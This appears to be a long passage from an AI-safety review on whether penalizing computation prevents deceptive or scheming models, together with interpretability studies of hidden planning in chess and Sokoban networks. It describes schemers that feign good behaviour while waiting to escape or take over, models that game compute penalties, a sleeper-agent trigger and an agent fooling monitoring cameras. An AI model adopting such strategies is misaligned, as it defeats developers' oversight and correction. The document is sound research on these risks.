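When a transformer reasons in text, every token counts as readable, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass through the network. In a latent-reasoning model, every hidden step adds to the opaque serial depth. If the model can also save hidden states in permanent memory and work on them again later, the number of layers and tokens does not limit this depth.

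Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned them by imitating material people can understand, as long as developers have not added new kinds of output or trained the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. The tokens still count if later training, including a harsh length penalty, makes the text hard to follow. This rule lets developers calculate the figure before training, from the design and the training plan. The figure therefore describes what a design allows, which can differ from what a trained model does.

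For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and a context of *S* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation, with each logarithm rounded up:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

The one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a context of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 1,976, while a detailed count gives 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same model is more than twice as high because they allow each gate to do less. Doubling the number of layers doubles the result, but doubling the width raises it by only about 5%, so tracking this number alone would largely miss growth in width.

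The depth figure can also be too high. About 12,200 of the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, comes from a routine that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues say the routine clearly isn't capable of dangerous hidden reasoning, and regard its effect on the figure as a flaw in their definition.

Sheffield and colleagues think depth is still worth tracking, because a model can consider many strategies in parallel but may eventually have to develop one of them step by step. For example, a model seems to need a lot of serial thought to set up a copy of itself outside its developers' control. This is a plausible claim about what such plans require, but it needs support from tests of what models can do without written reasoning, which a later section covers. To capture width, they suggest also measuring the total computation that can happen without passing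 through readable text. A group of agents that exchange hidden states could do far more of this than a single model.

### Which penalties leave the route open

A penalty on depth alone still allows parallel search, up to the width of the network, on any task that doesn't have to be done step by step. Developers could impose such a penalty without intending to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that with one processor for each gate, the time a circuit takes is proportional to its depth. A penalty on response time can therefore act as a depth penalty, while a penalty on total operations or electricity acts more like a size penalty.

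A penalty on size alone rules out the widest searches but only lightly penalizes a long search that uses few gates. In the ten-turn game, it would favour the program that skips positions, which has a depth of about 3,200. Excluding both kinds of search requires penalties on both size and depth. Limits of 100,000 gates and a depth of 1,000 would rule out every search in the table. The program could still evaluate about 100 positions in parallel, so these limits would make it more valuable to precompute rules of thumb for choosing the right 100.

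Penalizing network size may also hurt performance more than penalizing depth. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points to double descent, a pattern in which a growing network first gets better on new examples, then worse, and then better again. Performance is worst when the network is just large enough to fit its training data, and a strong preference for the smallest network that fits would select one of about that size. The post's author doesn't see this problem with penalizing depth. If that is right, a depth penalty would hurt performance less, but it would leave wide search open.

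One commenter on the post proposed a single penalty on both size and depth, based on treating the circuit as a physical object. Gates take up room and signals take time to travel between them, so a larger circuit is also slower. Looking up an entry in a table of a million would then take on the order of 100 steps, the cube root of a million, instead of about 20. That discourages giant tables, but it might not stop the wide search in the ten-turn game. A million gates fit in a cube 100 gates across, and signals could probably cross it well before a serial program had evaluated its 63 positions.

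For models that reason in text, the effect depends on which tokens developers penalize. If they penalize only the length of the longest chain of thought, a model can reduce the penalty by writing many short chains in parallel and taking a vote on the answer. Splitting the work this way doesn't help if every token is penalized. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues cite results from four mathematics benchmarks in which one long chain consistently beat voting among shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. In mathematics at least, avoiding a length penalty this way makes a model less capable.

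## Whether a fast program can still deceive

A compute penalty could make a model safer by removing deception, even if it left plenty of goal-directed computation in place. It might remove deception because a model that behaves well only to serve some other goal has to reason about that goal and keep checking whether it is time to stop behaving well. This should take more computation than just doing the task.

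### Christiano's intuition

Christiano relied on this reasoning in *Open question*, where he suspected that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a daemon, an agent that solves the problem only to serve its own goals. A circuit with a hard-coded decision to predict well would be smaller than a daemon and could never change that decision later.

A commenter tried to construct a counterexample in which a circuit has to predict what Christiano would say after thinking about a question for some number of steps, up to 100. A circuit that always simulates all 100 steps is smaller than one that can stop at any point. If Christiano resolves never to use the extra steps on the kinds of question that come up in training, the smaller circuit predicts perfectly there. When an unfamiliar question arrives, the simulated Christiano can use the extra steps to scheme. But someone replied that a circuit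 that simulates only one step would be just as accurate in training, have no extra steps, and be smaller still, which is the kind of reduction in size Christiano had in mind.

A general proof is much harder. The natural method is to describe a procedure that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit for the same task. But someone could scramble a daemon cryptographically, so that its reasoning about whether to cooperate can't feasibly be separated from its predictions. Christiano points out that no efficient procedure could then do this, which rules out most of the obvious proof strategies. The smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to show that it does without giving an efficient way to find it.

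Training has to find the honest program, so its existence alone isn't enough for developers. In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, Colognese says his case for penalties depends on a sufficiently diverse space of programs. Ideally, every misbehaving program would have an honest counterpart that does the same useful work and does nothing whenever the other misbehaves. Without that counterpart, the fastest program available may be one that misbehaves.

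Christiano thought the question about smallest circuits was a good place to start because intuitions about it are unusually clear. He didn't think it mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic training also strongly favours simple programs.

### A small circuit that learns

A year later, Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit for a task can produce deceptive behaviour after all. In this argument, the circuit finds and runs a second program, which does the deceiving.

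Some tasks come with their own training data, such as "classify this image according to these labelled examples". Each set of examples calls for a different classifier, so a circuit that handles many such tasks may have to learn a classifier on the spot, which researchers call meta-learning. Hubinger assumes that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well on average searches for a good policy and runs it. He also assumes that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive. He uses "deceptive" more broadly than in "deceptive alignment", for any policy that generalizes badly enough to cause a malign failure.

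Christiano had asked about a single problem, so Hubinger combines the whole set into one task. He treats each task as a Markov decision process, with its own states, actions, starting conditions and rewards. The combined task works as follows:

- It contains every state of every original task, with labels that keep them distinct.
- Each state allows the same actions as before, with the same rewards and consequences, and no action leads from one original task into another.
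- An episode begins by choosing one of the original tasks at random, each with equal probability, and then a starting state from that task.

Write *V*(π, *T*) for the total reward that a policy π can expect in task *T*. If the combined task *T*\* consists of *n* original tasks, then:

*V*(π, *T*\*) = (*V*(π, *T*₁) + … + *V*(π, *Tₙ*)) ÷ *n*

A circuit that earns 6, 9 and 9 on three tasks, for example, has an expected score of 8 on the combined task. The smallest circuit that earns at least 8 on the combined task is therefore also the smallest that averages at least 8 across the set, which is the circuit that learns. By assumption, this circuit finds and runs a deceptive policy on one of the original tasks, and some episodes of the combined task start in that task. So the combined task is a single task whose smallest circuit deceives.

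In a comment, Wentworth noted that the proof doesn't use the meaning of "deceptive". If the smallest circuit for a set of tasks prints the number 7 on one of them, the same steps prove that some single task has a smallest circuit that prints 7. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches. The converse is trivial because a single task is a set with one member, so Wentworth concluded that the open problems about sets and about single tasks are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general and said that the details about search were there to make its assumptions plausible.

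The proof shows that anyone who expects a small circuit to deceive on one task among many must also expect one to deceive on some single, very varied task. The proof alone adds no evidence that small circuits deceive, since any stronger conclusion depends on its assumptions.

### Why a fast search finds slow programs

Hubinger expects deception because the fastest way to search for a program usually doesn't find the fastest program. Suppose, for illustration, that a search can find a good policy in 1 million steps, and that this policy takes 10,000 steps to run. Finding an equally good policy that runs in 100 steps would take 50 million steps. A penalty on total time, meaning search time plus running time, favours the first policy at 1.01 million steps, even though it runs 100 times slower than necessary. The extra 9,900 running steps leave plenty of room for the reasoning that developers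 hoped to eliminate.

If the circuit uses the policy many times, however, a penalty would favour looking for a faster one. Over 10,000 uses, the slow policy takes 101 million steps in all, including the search, and the fast one takes 51 million. On these numbers, the danger is greatest when a model learns something new and uses it only a few times.

Hubinger also expects a quick search to find the programs that are easiest to reach. These are likely to be simple, and he thinks simple programs are especially likely to deceive. A short program can solve a complex task by optimizing very powerfully for a simple goal. Most simple goals are not what developers want, and many optimizers with such goals would benefit from getting through training and defecting later. A penalty on the circuit's total computation might therefore control only the outer program and leave the inner program about as risky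 as one selected for simplicity. Hubinger notes that the argument about simple programs does not straightforwardly apply to real machine-learning systems.

### Storing the policy instead of learning it

In his *Alignment Newsletter*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found it strange that the fastest program would learn a policy instead of having it built in. People use machine learning to recognize images because nobody can write the program directly, but a directly written program would be faster. Christiano's intuition implies that a fast program leaves out reasoning about whether to cooperate, and Shah thought that, by the same logic, it would also leave out the search and keep only the result.

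Shah compared the learning program with a giant lookup table. In a completely predictable environment, the table only needs to store one sequence of actions. In an unpredictable one, a full table might be exponentially larger and too slow to use, but a program could store responses to more abstract kinds of situations. If the program had to handle several tasks, a few nested conditions could identify the task and call the right policy.

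Hubinger replied that the smallest circuit and the fastest program are different things. A table may be quick to consult, but every entry takes up gates, so its circuit is large. He also doubted that a table would always be faster. His example was finding the lowest point of a convex (bowl-shaped) function. Stepping downhill works for all such functions, whereas a table needs an entry for each one, and finding the right entry in a huge table takes time.

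Hubinger concedes that the smallest circuit for a few problems is probably a table of stored answers. But the table grows with every problem added, while a learning procedure takes about the same amount of computation for each one. If a learning circuit took 1 million gates and each stored answer took 20, the learning circuit would be smaller once there were more than 50,000 problems.

Shah accepted that a table would lose if the set of inputs were infinite. He still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics, because he saw meta-learning as a method for when the good heuristics are still unknown. He also argued that a suitable choice of machine would make the fastest program and the smallest circuit the same, but he later withdrew this argument.

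Much of the disagreement depends on the penalty. Shah's expectation seems right if developers penalize only time and leave plenty of room for storage, while Hubinger's seems right if they penalize circuit size in a very varied environment. Part of Hubinger's assumption is now easy to believe, because language models routinely learn new tasks from examples in their prompts. It is much less clear that this learning is a search over programs, some of which have goals of their own. Vendrov, who doubts that training favours inner search, rejected the argument at this step.

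### Making the penalty carry over

Hubinger suggests that his counterexample might fail if developers could get the circuit to apply the same penalty in its own search. He calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

In 2021, Christiano called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. But he wondered whether the search for small circuits had caused the deception, since the harm comes from a second search that nobody penalized. He described how developers might extend the penalty to that second search. Suppose they have a way of penalizing computation that never produces deceivers and works as well as any other method. They use it to train a model that makes long-range forecasts by searching for a smaller predictor with a good record on past data.

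The people who judge the forecast can't wait years to see whether it comes true, so they must rely on the predictor's record and on how the model found the predictor. If they understand why the penalized search is safer, they will trust a predictor found that way over one found by an unsafe search whenever the two disagree. Their ratings would then train the model to search safely too. Christiano said it was totally unclear whether this could work, but he thought it plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample should not put people off penalties. The proposal requires a penalized search that loses no performance, which is a demanding requirement given that penalties reduced the performance of models that had to solve hard graph-colouring problems.

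Other researchers looked for a penalty that would carry over automatically. The 2022 literature review on the speed prior describes an attempt based on a very simple search through a list of all programs. The search runs the first program for one step, adds the second and runs both for a step, then adds the third, and so on. They hoped to find a version that was itself the fastest search and also found the fastest programs. The attempt produced no useful result, partly because the search behaved too discontinuously to analyse.

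### An honest program and two deceivers

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous post, does not fully accept Hubinger's proof. It compares three programs that training might produce if it penalized both length and running time. Each contains a planner, so none avoids search, and each encodes the fact that a world exists outside training.

The honest program stores a good approximation of the trainers' goal and pursues it. The slow deceiver stores only a very simple goal of its own. In every episode, before it can start on the task, it has to work out that passing training would serve this goal, and then work out what the trainers want. The fast deceiver stores both goals, along with a test of whether it is still in training. The test might be whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a very large number from a cryptographic challenge.

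| Program | What it stores besides the planner and its knowledge | What it computes besides a plan for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest program | The trainers' goal | Nothing |
| Slow deceiver | A very simple goal of its own | Why it should behave well, and what the trainers want |
| Fast deceiver | The trainers' goal, its own goal and a test for training | The result of the test |

The fast deceiver is both longer and slower than the honest program, though only slightly, so neither penalty favours it. The slow deceiver takes longer to run but may have a shorter description, because its own goal is simpler than the trainers'. Training favours the honest program over the slow deceiver if:

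(charge in bits per step) × (extra steps the deceiver takes) > (bits the deceiver saves)

The result therefore depends on how heavily the prior penalizes running time relative to program length. The usual speed prior penalizes time very lightly, counting a doubling of running time as one more bit. Suppose the honest program takes a million steps, the slow deceiver takes two million, and storing the trainers' goal takes 30 bits more than storing the simple one. The deceiver's extra time adds one bit and its simpler goal saves 30, so the prior gives it about 500 million times as much weight as the honest program. The honest program would get more weight only if the deceiver took over a billion times as long. If developers instead added one bit for every 10,000 steps, the deceiver's extra time would add 100 bits, and the prior would favor the honest program.

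The post's author expects storing a useful fact to take less computation than rediscovering it, because a program that searches for the fact has to consider several candidates. The author calls this intuition vague but thinks researchers could measure the tradeoff on models similar to those of 2022.

The post also describes how developers could apply the penalty. They would first let a network run only a few times before it acts, then slowly raise the limit until it performs well. At the lowest limit that works, the honest program should have just enough time to finish, but the slow deceiver should not. The 2022 review argues that this probably would not work for large models and varied tasks, because it would take a great deal of computation and a single increase might give both programs enough time.

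One commenter also objected to the assumption of a shared planner, doubting that gradient descent produces planners that work equally well with any goal. If it doesn't, comparing programs that differ only in their goals may have little bearing on real networks. The author replied that a goal spread across many heuristics would take up more space, so a deceiver would need even more space to hold a goal besides the one it needs for the task.

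### Demski's tie and Kosoy's equations

In *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, Demski had reached a more modest conclusion using the lenient rate of one bit per doubling of running time. Demski assumed that a program can be intelligent only through brute-force search or through stored knowledge that saves it an exponential amount of searching. Under that assumption, searching for an answer adds as many bits of running-time penalty as storing the answer adds to the program's length. A daemon that solves a problem by searching can therefore at best tie with a program that contains the solution. This holds even if the daemon searches cleverly, because the knowledge that shortens its search also takes up bits.

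Demski called the argument "very fake" and hoped it might inspire some real mathematics. Even if the argument succeeded, a tie would offer little reassurance, since training might then produce either program.

Kosoy objected that some short algorithms save far more searching than this assumption allows for their length. Her example was a system of linear equations. If there are 40 equations in 40 unknowns, and each unknown is either 0 or 1, trying every combination means checking about a trillion. Gaussian elimination, the standard method of combining equations to remove one unknown at a time, takes on the order of 64,000 operations. With 400 equations and unknowns, there are 2^400 combinations, but elimination takes only about 64 million operations, and the program stays the same length.

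Under the speed prior, 64 million operations add a penalty of about 26 bits, while storing the answer adds 400. Once the system of equations is large enough, a program that computes the answer is therefore more probable than one that stores it. A daemon with a similarly efficient planning method could likewise be more probable than the plain solution.

Kosoy thought Demski's assumption more plausible for NP-hard problems, which have no known efficient method of this kind. But if such problems were a good model of intelligence, any intelligent agent would need an enormously long description, and brute force would be the best way to build one. She thought they were more likely a bad model. Demski had already granted that the worst case for daemons would be kinds of intelligence that don't resemble search and nobody has fully catalogued.

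### How much thinking scheming takes

The comparisons so far don't show how much extra computation deception would take in a real network. Carlsmith tried to estimate this in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to get power later. A schemer has to do at least two kinds of reasoning that an honest model can skip, namely deciding that good behaviour serves its goals and checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. If it also undermines its developers in the meantime, for instance by putting hidden flaws in the code it writes, it has to avoid getting caught.

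Carlsmith expects a capable model to find the decision to behave well fairly easy. He thinks checking for a safe moment to misbehave is harder, especially if developers keep offering the model fake opportunities. He compares it to planning a theft in a surveillance state whose police try to trick people into crime and control much of what they know. If the model checks too rarely, it may miss its chance, and if it thinks about escape too much, its work suffers and training corrects it. Undermining its developers is harder still, because the model then has to act differently from a loyal one, which it doesn't have to do if it is only pretending to be loyal.

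Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a schemer needs just to decide to behave well. He imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 serial steps on each input and uses at least ten of them on this decision, which is about 0.1% of the steps it could have used on the task. The schemer's advantage is that its goal may be simpler to represent. Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. He thinks it would be strange if so small a reduction in parameters outweighed extra computation that is a thousand times larger as a percentage. However, the two percentages measure different resources, so comparing them assumes some way to weigh parameters against computation.

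Carlsmith's guess of 10,000 steps was reasonable, since it falls within the range of depths that researchers have since calculated for open language models. But a language model makes one pass for each token, and on later passes it can reuse some of the internal results of earlier ones. If it worked out once that it should behave well and used that conclusion throughout a 1,000-token answer, the ten steps would be 0.0001% of ten million, which would close the thousandfold gap. Carlsmith acknowledges that his calculation may not apply to models with memory, or to models that can do this reasoning in parallel with their ordinary work.

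Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. He also warns that both effects could easily be negligible compared with the noise in training. A difference of 0.1% would matter only if training optimized very precisely, and the length of the scratchpad or a decision to stop training a little earlier could matter more. Developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or by setting traps that take more thought to detect. Colognese similarly argues that checks during training force a deceptive program to use more computation to avoid them.

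### Memory and the side effects of a penalty

Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) weighs the case for penalties against several difficulties. Memory may be the most serious of these for deception. A deceptive model that stores what its trainers want is penalized only for looking it up each time. If it can also carry information from one episode to the next, it can work out a plan once and use it indefinitely. The comparison between honest and deceptive programs agrees that a speed prior may then have no real effect, and recommends that developers avoid giving models this kind of memory. Agents that keep notes between tasks already have such memory, although developers can at least read notes in plain language.

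Carlsmith has a partial answer. A stored conclusion such as "do well in training" takes up space, much as a goal does, so a schemer that stores it gives up some of the advantage of a simple goal. Training might also strengthen the stored conclusion directly and remove the hidden goal that led to it, which would leave a model that simply tries to do well. A schemer also cannot store a conclusion about whether now is a good time to escape, because the answer changes.

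A deceptive model might also manipulate the penalty. Colognese considers networks that can answer at an early layer and lose reward for using later ones. A model that is already deceptive could withhold one key detail of its answer until the later layers to gain more time to think. If developers penalize only serial steps, they may miss deceptive reasoning that runs in parallel with the task.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* also considers a different kind of dishonesty, in a reporter trained to answer questions about what a model knows. Developers want the reporter to translate the model's knowledge directly. A reporter that instead predicts what a human would believe would give the same answers where humans judge correctly, but false ones where the model knows better. Earlier work by Christiano and two colleagues suggested that a penalty on computation might favour the direct translator, because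 the other reporter has to simulate a human's whole process of inference. Hubinger is more sceptical, because a direct translator may be so long and complicated that its speed doesn't compensate, and a penalty strong enough to make length irrelevant would favour a lookup table over both.

This makes the balance between speed and simplicity difficult to set. Hubinger could often argue only that some suitable speed prior exists, which does little to help a developer find it. A penalty on circuit size avoids this tuning, because the number of gates already reflects both computation and description length. He knew of no reason why the resulting balance would be right for preventing deception, but also of no strong reason why it would be wrong.

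Penalties can also make models generalize badly. Hubinger's example is a program that predicts how spheres bounce in a box. If the spheres mostly stay near their neighbours during training, a fast program will check only neighbours for collisions. With 100 spheres, there are 4,950 pairs to check, but only 300 are neighbouring pairs if each sphere has six neighbours. The faster program is just as accurate until the spheres mix, and then it fails completely. A preference for simplicity would favour the general rule, which is shorter because it makes no exceptions. Hubinger thinks more varied training might solve much of this problem, and Colognese suggests testing for generalization during training. Either remedy would weaken the case for reducing computation as far as possible.

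Hubinger also cited double descent as evidence against speed priors, but a commenter disputed its relevance. The double descent experiments vary a network's width, and networks of the same depth take roughly the same time to run, so the smaller networks were not much faster.

Hubinger doubted that a speed prior could solve these problems alone but thought that moving towards one would probably increase safety. He also saw a reasonable chance that it would make models less competitive, in which case he wasn't sure that developers should trade competitiveness for safety in this way.

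Researchers have not settled the theoretical dispute. Richard Ngo's August 2026 history of the field, *What just happened*, links to Christiano's question and praises the early insight that learned policies could have goals of their own, but it does not reassess whether penalizing computation would prevent such goals from leading to deception. Ngo also complains that most alignment research no longer aims for this kind of conceptual progress, which may partly explain why the dispute is still open.

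### Honest search and stored deception

A penalty could reduce either deception or search without reducing the other. Even with an ideal exchange rate, the honest program that won the three-way comparison would still be a mesa-optimizer. It would search for ways to reach a goal that only approximates what the trainers want, and in a new situation it could pursue the wrong thing very effectively.

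A commenter on that comparison imagined an agent that learns to keep diamonds safe. The agent discovers that its trainers judge its work through cameras, and it fools the cameras when it gets the chance. The post's author agreed that the argument for penalties does not apply to this agent, because it has no secret second goal. Fooling the cameras is part of how it earns its reward. If that takes less computation than guarding diamonds, a compute penalty would encourage the deception.

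The argument also considers only which finished programs a penalty favours. A model might pick up a wrong goal early in training, before it knows it is being trained, and later start deceiving to protect that goal. The author calls this path dependence. Even if the honest program is faster, training changes a model gradually and may never turn the deceiver into it.

A penalty could instead remove search and leave deception, much as the language models in *Sleeper Agents* kept their harmful response to a trigger without the written reasoning behind it. Christiano's argument still gives a reason to expect training under a penalty to remove the test for the trigger, because an honest program doesn't need one. But removing that single test would save little computation, and training may not be precise enough to remove it.

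## Whether displaced planning can be found inside a network

If a penalty moves planning into a network instead of removing it, developers might still find it by examining the network while it runs. They would first need to define planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require that an agent form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, that it evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an objective represented inside the network. Researchers have had the most success finding plans and the least finding objectives.

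### Probing and intervention

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, while its weights stay the same for every input. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some fact from the activations, such as which way a game-playing agent will go next. The usual kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer *k* a score:

score(*k*) = *w*ₖ · *g*

Here *g* is a list of activations and *w*ₖ is the list of weights the probe has learned for answer *k*. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products to get a score for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep probes small so that they can't compute the answer by themselves. They also compare each probe with one trained on the activations of an untrained network or on the raw input.

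A probe may find information that the network never uses, so researchers also intervene by changing the activations and observing the effect on behaviour. They can add *w*ₖ to *g*, which pushes the network towards answer *k*. They can also set some activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with activations from a run on a different input (activation patching).

Work on language models makes the same distinction. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates the places in a network where a probe can read information about future text from the places where patching that information changes the output. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it has an internal feature that represents a later word, and suppressing that feature also changes the words before the later one. Similarly, a poet who has already chosen a rhyme steers the whole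 line towards it instead of looking for a rhyme at the end.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess networks that play without a tree search are a natural place to look for displaced planning. Leela's move-suggesting network learns to predict which moves a tree search examined most. Once trained, it picks a move in a single pass, so any planning it does has moved into the network from the search.

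*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) tests whether a Leela network, while choosing a move, already represents the move it would play after the opponent's reply. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can guess where it might represent a move. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers selected about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player makes a follow-up move.

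The researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected this network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into a run on the original. In layer 10, copying the square where the follow-up move would land reduced the odds of the correct move by an average equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Of the remaining squares, excluding the altered one and the first move's destination, the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

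They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's square. Setting just one of this head's 4,096 connections to zero had a large effect in more than 10% of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. Removing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted where the follow-up would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

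Jenner and colleagues found strong evidence of look-ahead, but not of search. They tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. They also chose positions likely to require look-ahead and did not work out the network's algorithm.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a network compares alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it was almost evenly split between two first moves. Disturbing the square of one line's follow-up move often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it weighed the two against each other. Cruz also found signs of the player's third and fourth moves in the network, although the fourth was only faintly readable. The network handled positions differently depending on which squares the moves shared and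 whether checkmate was near. Cruz could not rule out that all this was sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated its layers with a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once, and identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network was confident. In confident positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67%, but those for the other move by only about 2%.

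The network therefore seems to process alternative moves separately and in parallel, a kind of wide computation that a limit on depth allows. Some of this separation comes from the network's design, since its final stage scores each move using only the squares where the move starts and ends. The chess results partly support the 2019 prediction that a strong chess network would learn something like a tree search, because they show look-ahead and some comparison of alternatives, although nobody has found a search tree.

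### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

A researcher who finds look-ahead in a network may still be unable to predict what it will play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to the activations after each layer to find the move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which this method gave the winning move at a middle or late layer, but the network's final output was a different move.

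The network was still looking ahead in the puzzles it failed. A probe could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved, and the connection that Jenner and colleagues found still mattered. But 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network's last layers favour cautious play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed.

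The training objective did not favor these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on the same puzzles, and on average it gave the winning move 93% of the weight. They suggest that the network learned to be cautious in ways that are sensible in ordinary games and applied that caution to puzzles where it was wrong.

The network finds the winning move but doesn't play it, so evidence of look-ahead could lead a researcher to expect the win, while the moves alone would suggest that the network never found it. Sandmann and colleagues warn that abilities hidden in this way may surface when a model is given unfamiliar inputs.

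### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Researchers know more about the plans of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one bad push may make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play it by trial and error, with no built-in planner or model of the game (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). Their main design has three layers that run three times before each move, and it keeps its activations from one move to the next. It solved 99% of the ordinary test levels, while the best network they tested with a structure designed for planning solved 84%.

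Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively few examples and do better with more time to compute. They tested the last of these by making trained agents wait up to ten steps before acting, and the agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

Bush and colleagues trained a probe on an agent of this design to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. The probe used only that square's 32 activations in one layer and chose among five possible answers, so it had just 160 weights. Its predictions, drawn on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one.

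To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long path for a box. The agent normally chose the short path. They then added the probe's weights to the activations to mark the short path as unused and the first step of the long path as planned. With this change, the agent solved 90% to 99% of the player levels by the long path, depending on the layer, and 56% to 81% of the box levels. Similar changes in random directions succeeded at most about a third of the time.

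In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Intervening on the plan changed a box's direction as intended 49% of the time. The rate rose to 82% when they counted success in at least one alternative direction, because the agent resisted pushes that would obviously trap a box.

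The two teams disagree about whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues say its planning resembles "parallelized bidirectional search". Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each competing plan and found none, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the best.

A later analysis of the agent's circuits may explain how both descriptions could fit. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found groups of activations that store future moves. The weights between these groups encode how each action changes a position, and they extend routes from both the boxes and the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can grow. An agent that works this way can reject a bad plan without scoring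 complete alternatives. It might not meet a strict definition of search, but it forms, tests and revises plans, which compute penalties are meant to discourage.

### Pacing to gain time

The same agent also gets extra time to compute. It runs a fixed nine layer passes before each move, but its activations carry over, so a move that changes nothing important gives it nine more passes to work on its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which looks like a mistake because every step reduces its reward by 0.1.

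Several results suggest that the agent paces in order to think:

- Most of the circles start within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete.
- On a scale where 100% is a perfect match with the agent's later actions, its plan scored 51% when a circle began, compared with 68% at similar times in other games. It then improved about 60% faster than usual.
- Making the agent wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles.
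- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent made the same next 30 moves or more in at least 60% of levels.

They also trained agents that could choose to wait, for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for waiting shrank, these agents waited more and walked in circles less, but their total time on the two stayed roughly constant.

Extra time mainly prevents hasty moves. In levels that the agent solved only when given six steps to think first, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without those steps. Finishing a level earns a reward of 10 and each step carries a penalty of only 0.1, so a few extra steps can be worthwhile if they help the agent finish.

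Pacing matters for compute penalties because the agent faces both a cap on computation per move and a penalty for each step. It gets around the cap by making more moves, and it accepts the step penalty, in effect a penalty on running time, when a better plan is worth more. Any agent that keeps its internal state between actions and has some harmless action available could do the same. An observer can see the agent circling in Sokoban, but an agent that uses a computer might reread a file instead, which would look like ordinary work. Probing did not help much either. Taufeeque and colleagues could read the agent's plan easily, but their probe for pacing scored only 31%.

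### Bundles of heuristics

In other networks, researchers have looked for an algorithm and found many narrow rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general procedure. For example, it classifies a neuron that favours the answer 5 as a rule for results between 4 and 6. Like the pair of rules in the match game, such rules are weak alone but can combine to give an exact answer. If one rule favours results from 150 to 159 and another favours results that end in 8, together they pick out 158.

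Later work on chess suggests that one network can contain both an algorithm and heuristics. Sandmann and colleagues place their results between the arithmetic findings and the evidence of learned planning. In one puzzle, Leela's early layers favored greedy captures, later layers favored checks, and only the final output was the winning knight sacrifice. Across whole games, stopping after 12 of the 15 layers gave a rating of 1,117, compared with 2,268 for the full network. In the puzzles Leela got wrong, a heuristic overrode the look-ahead.

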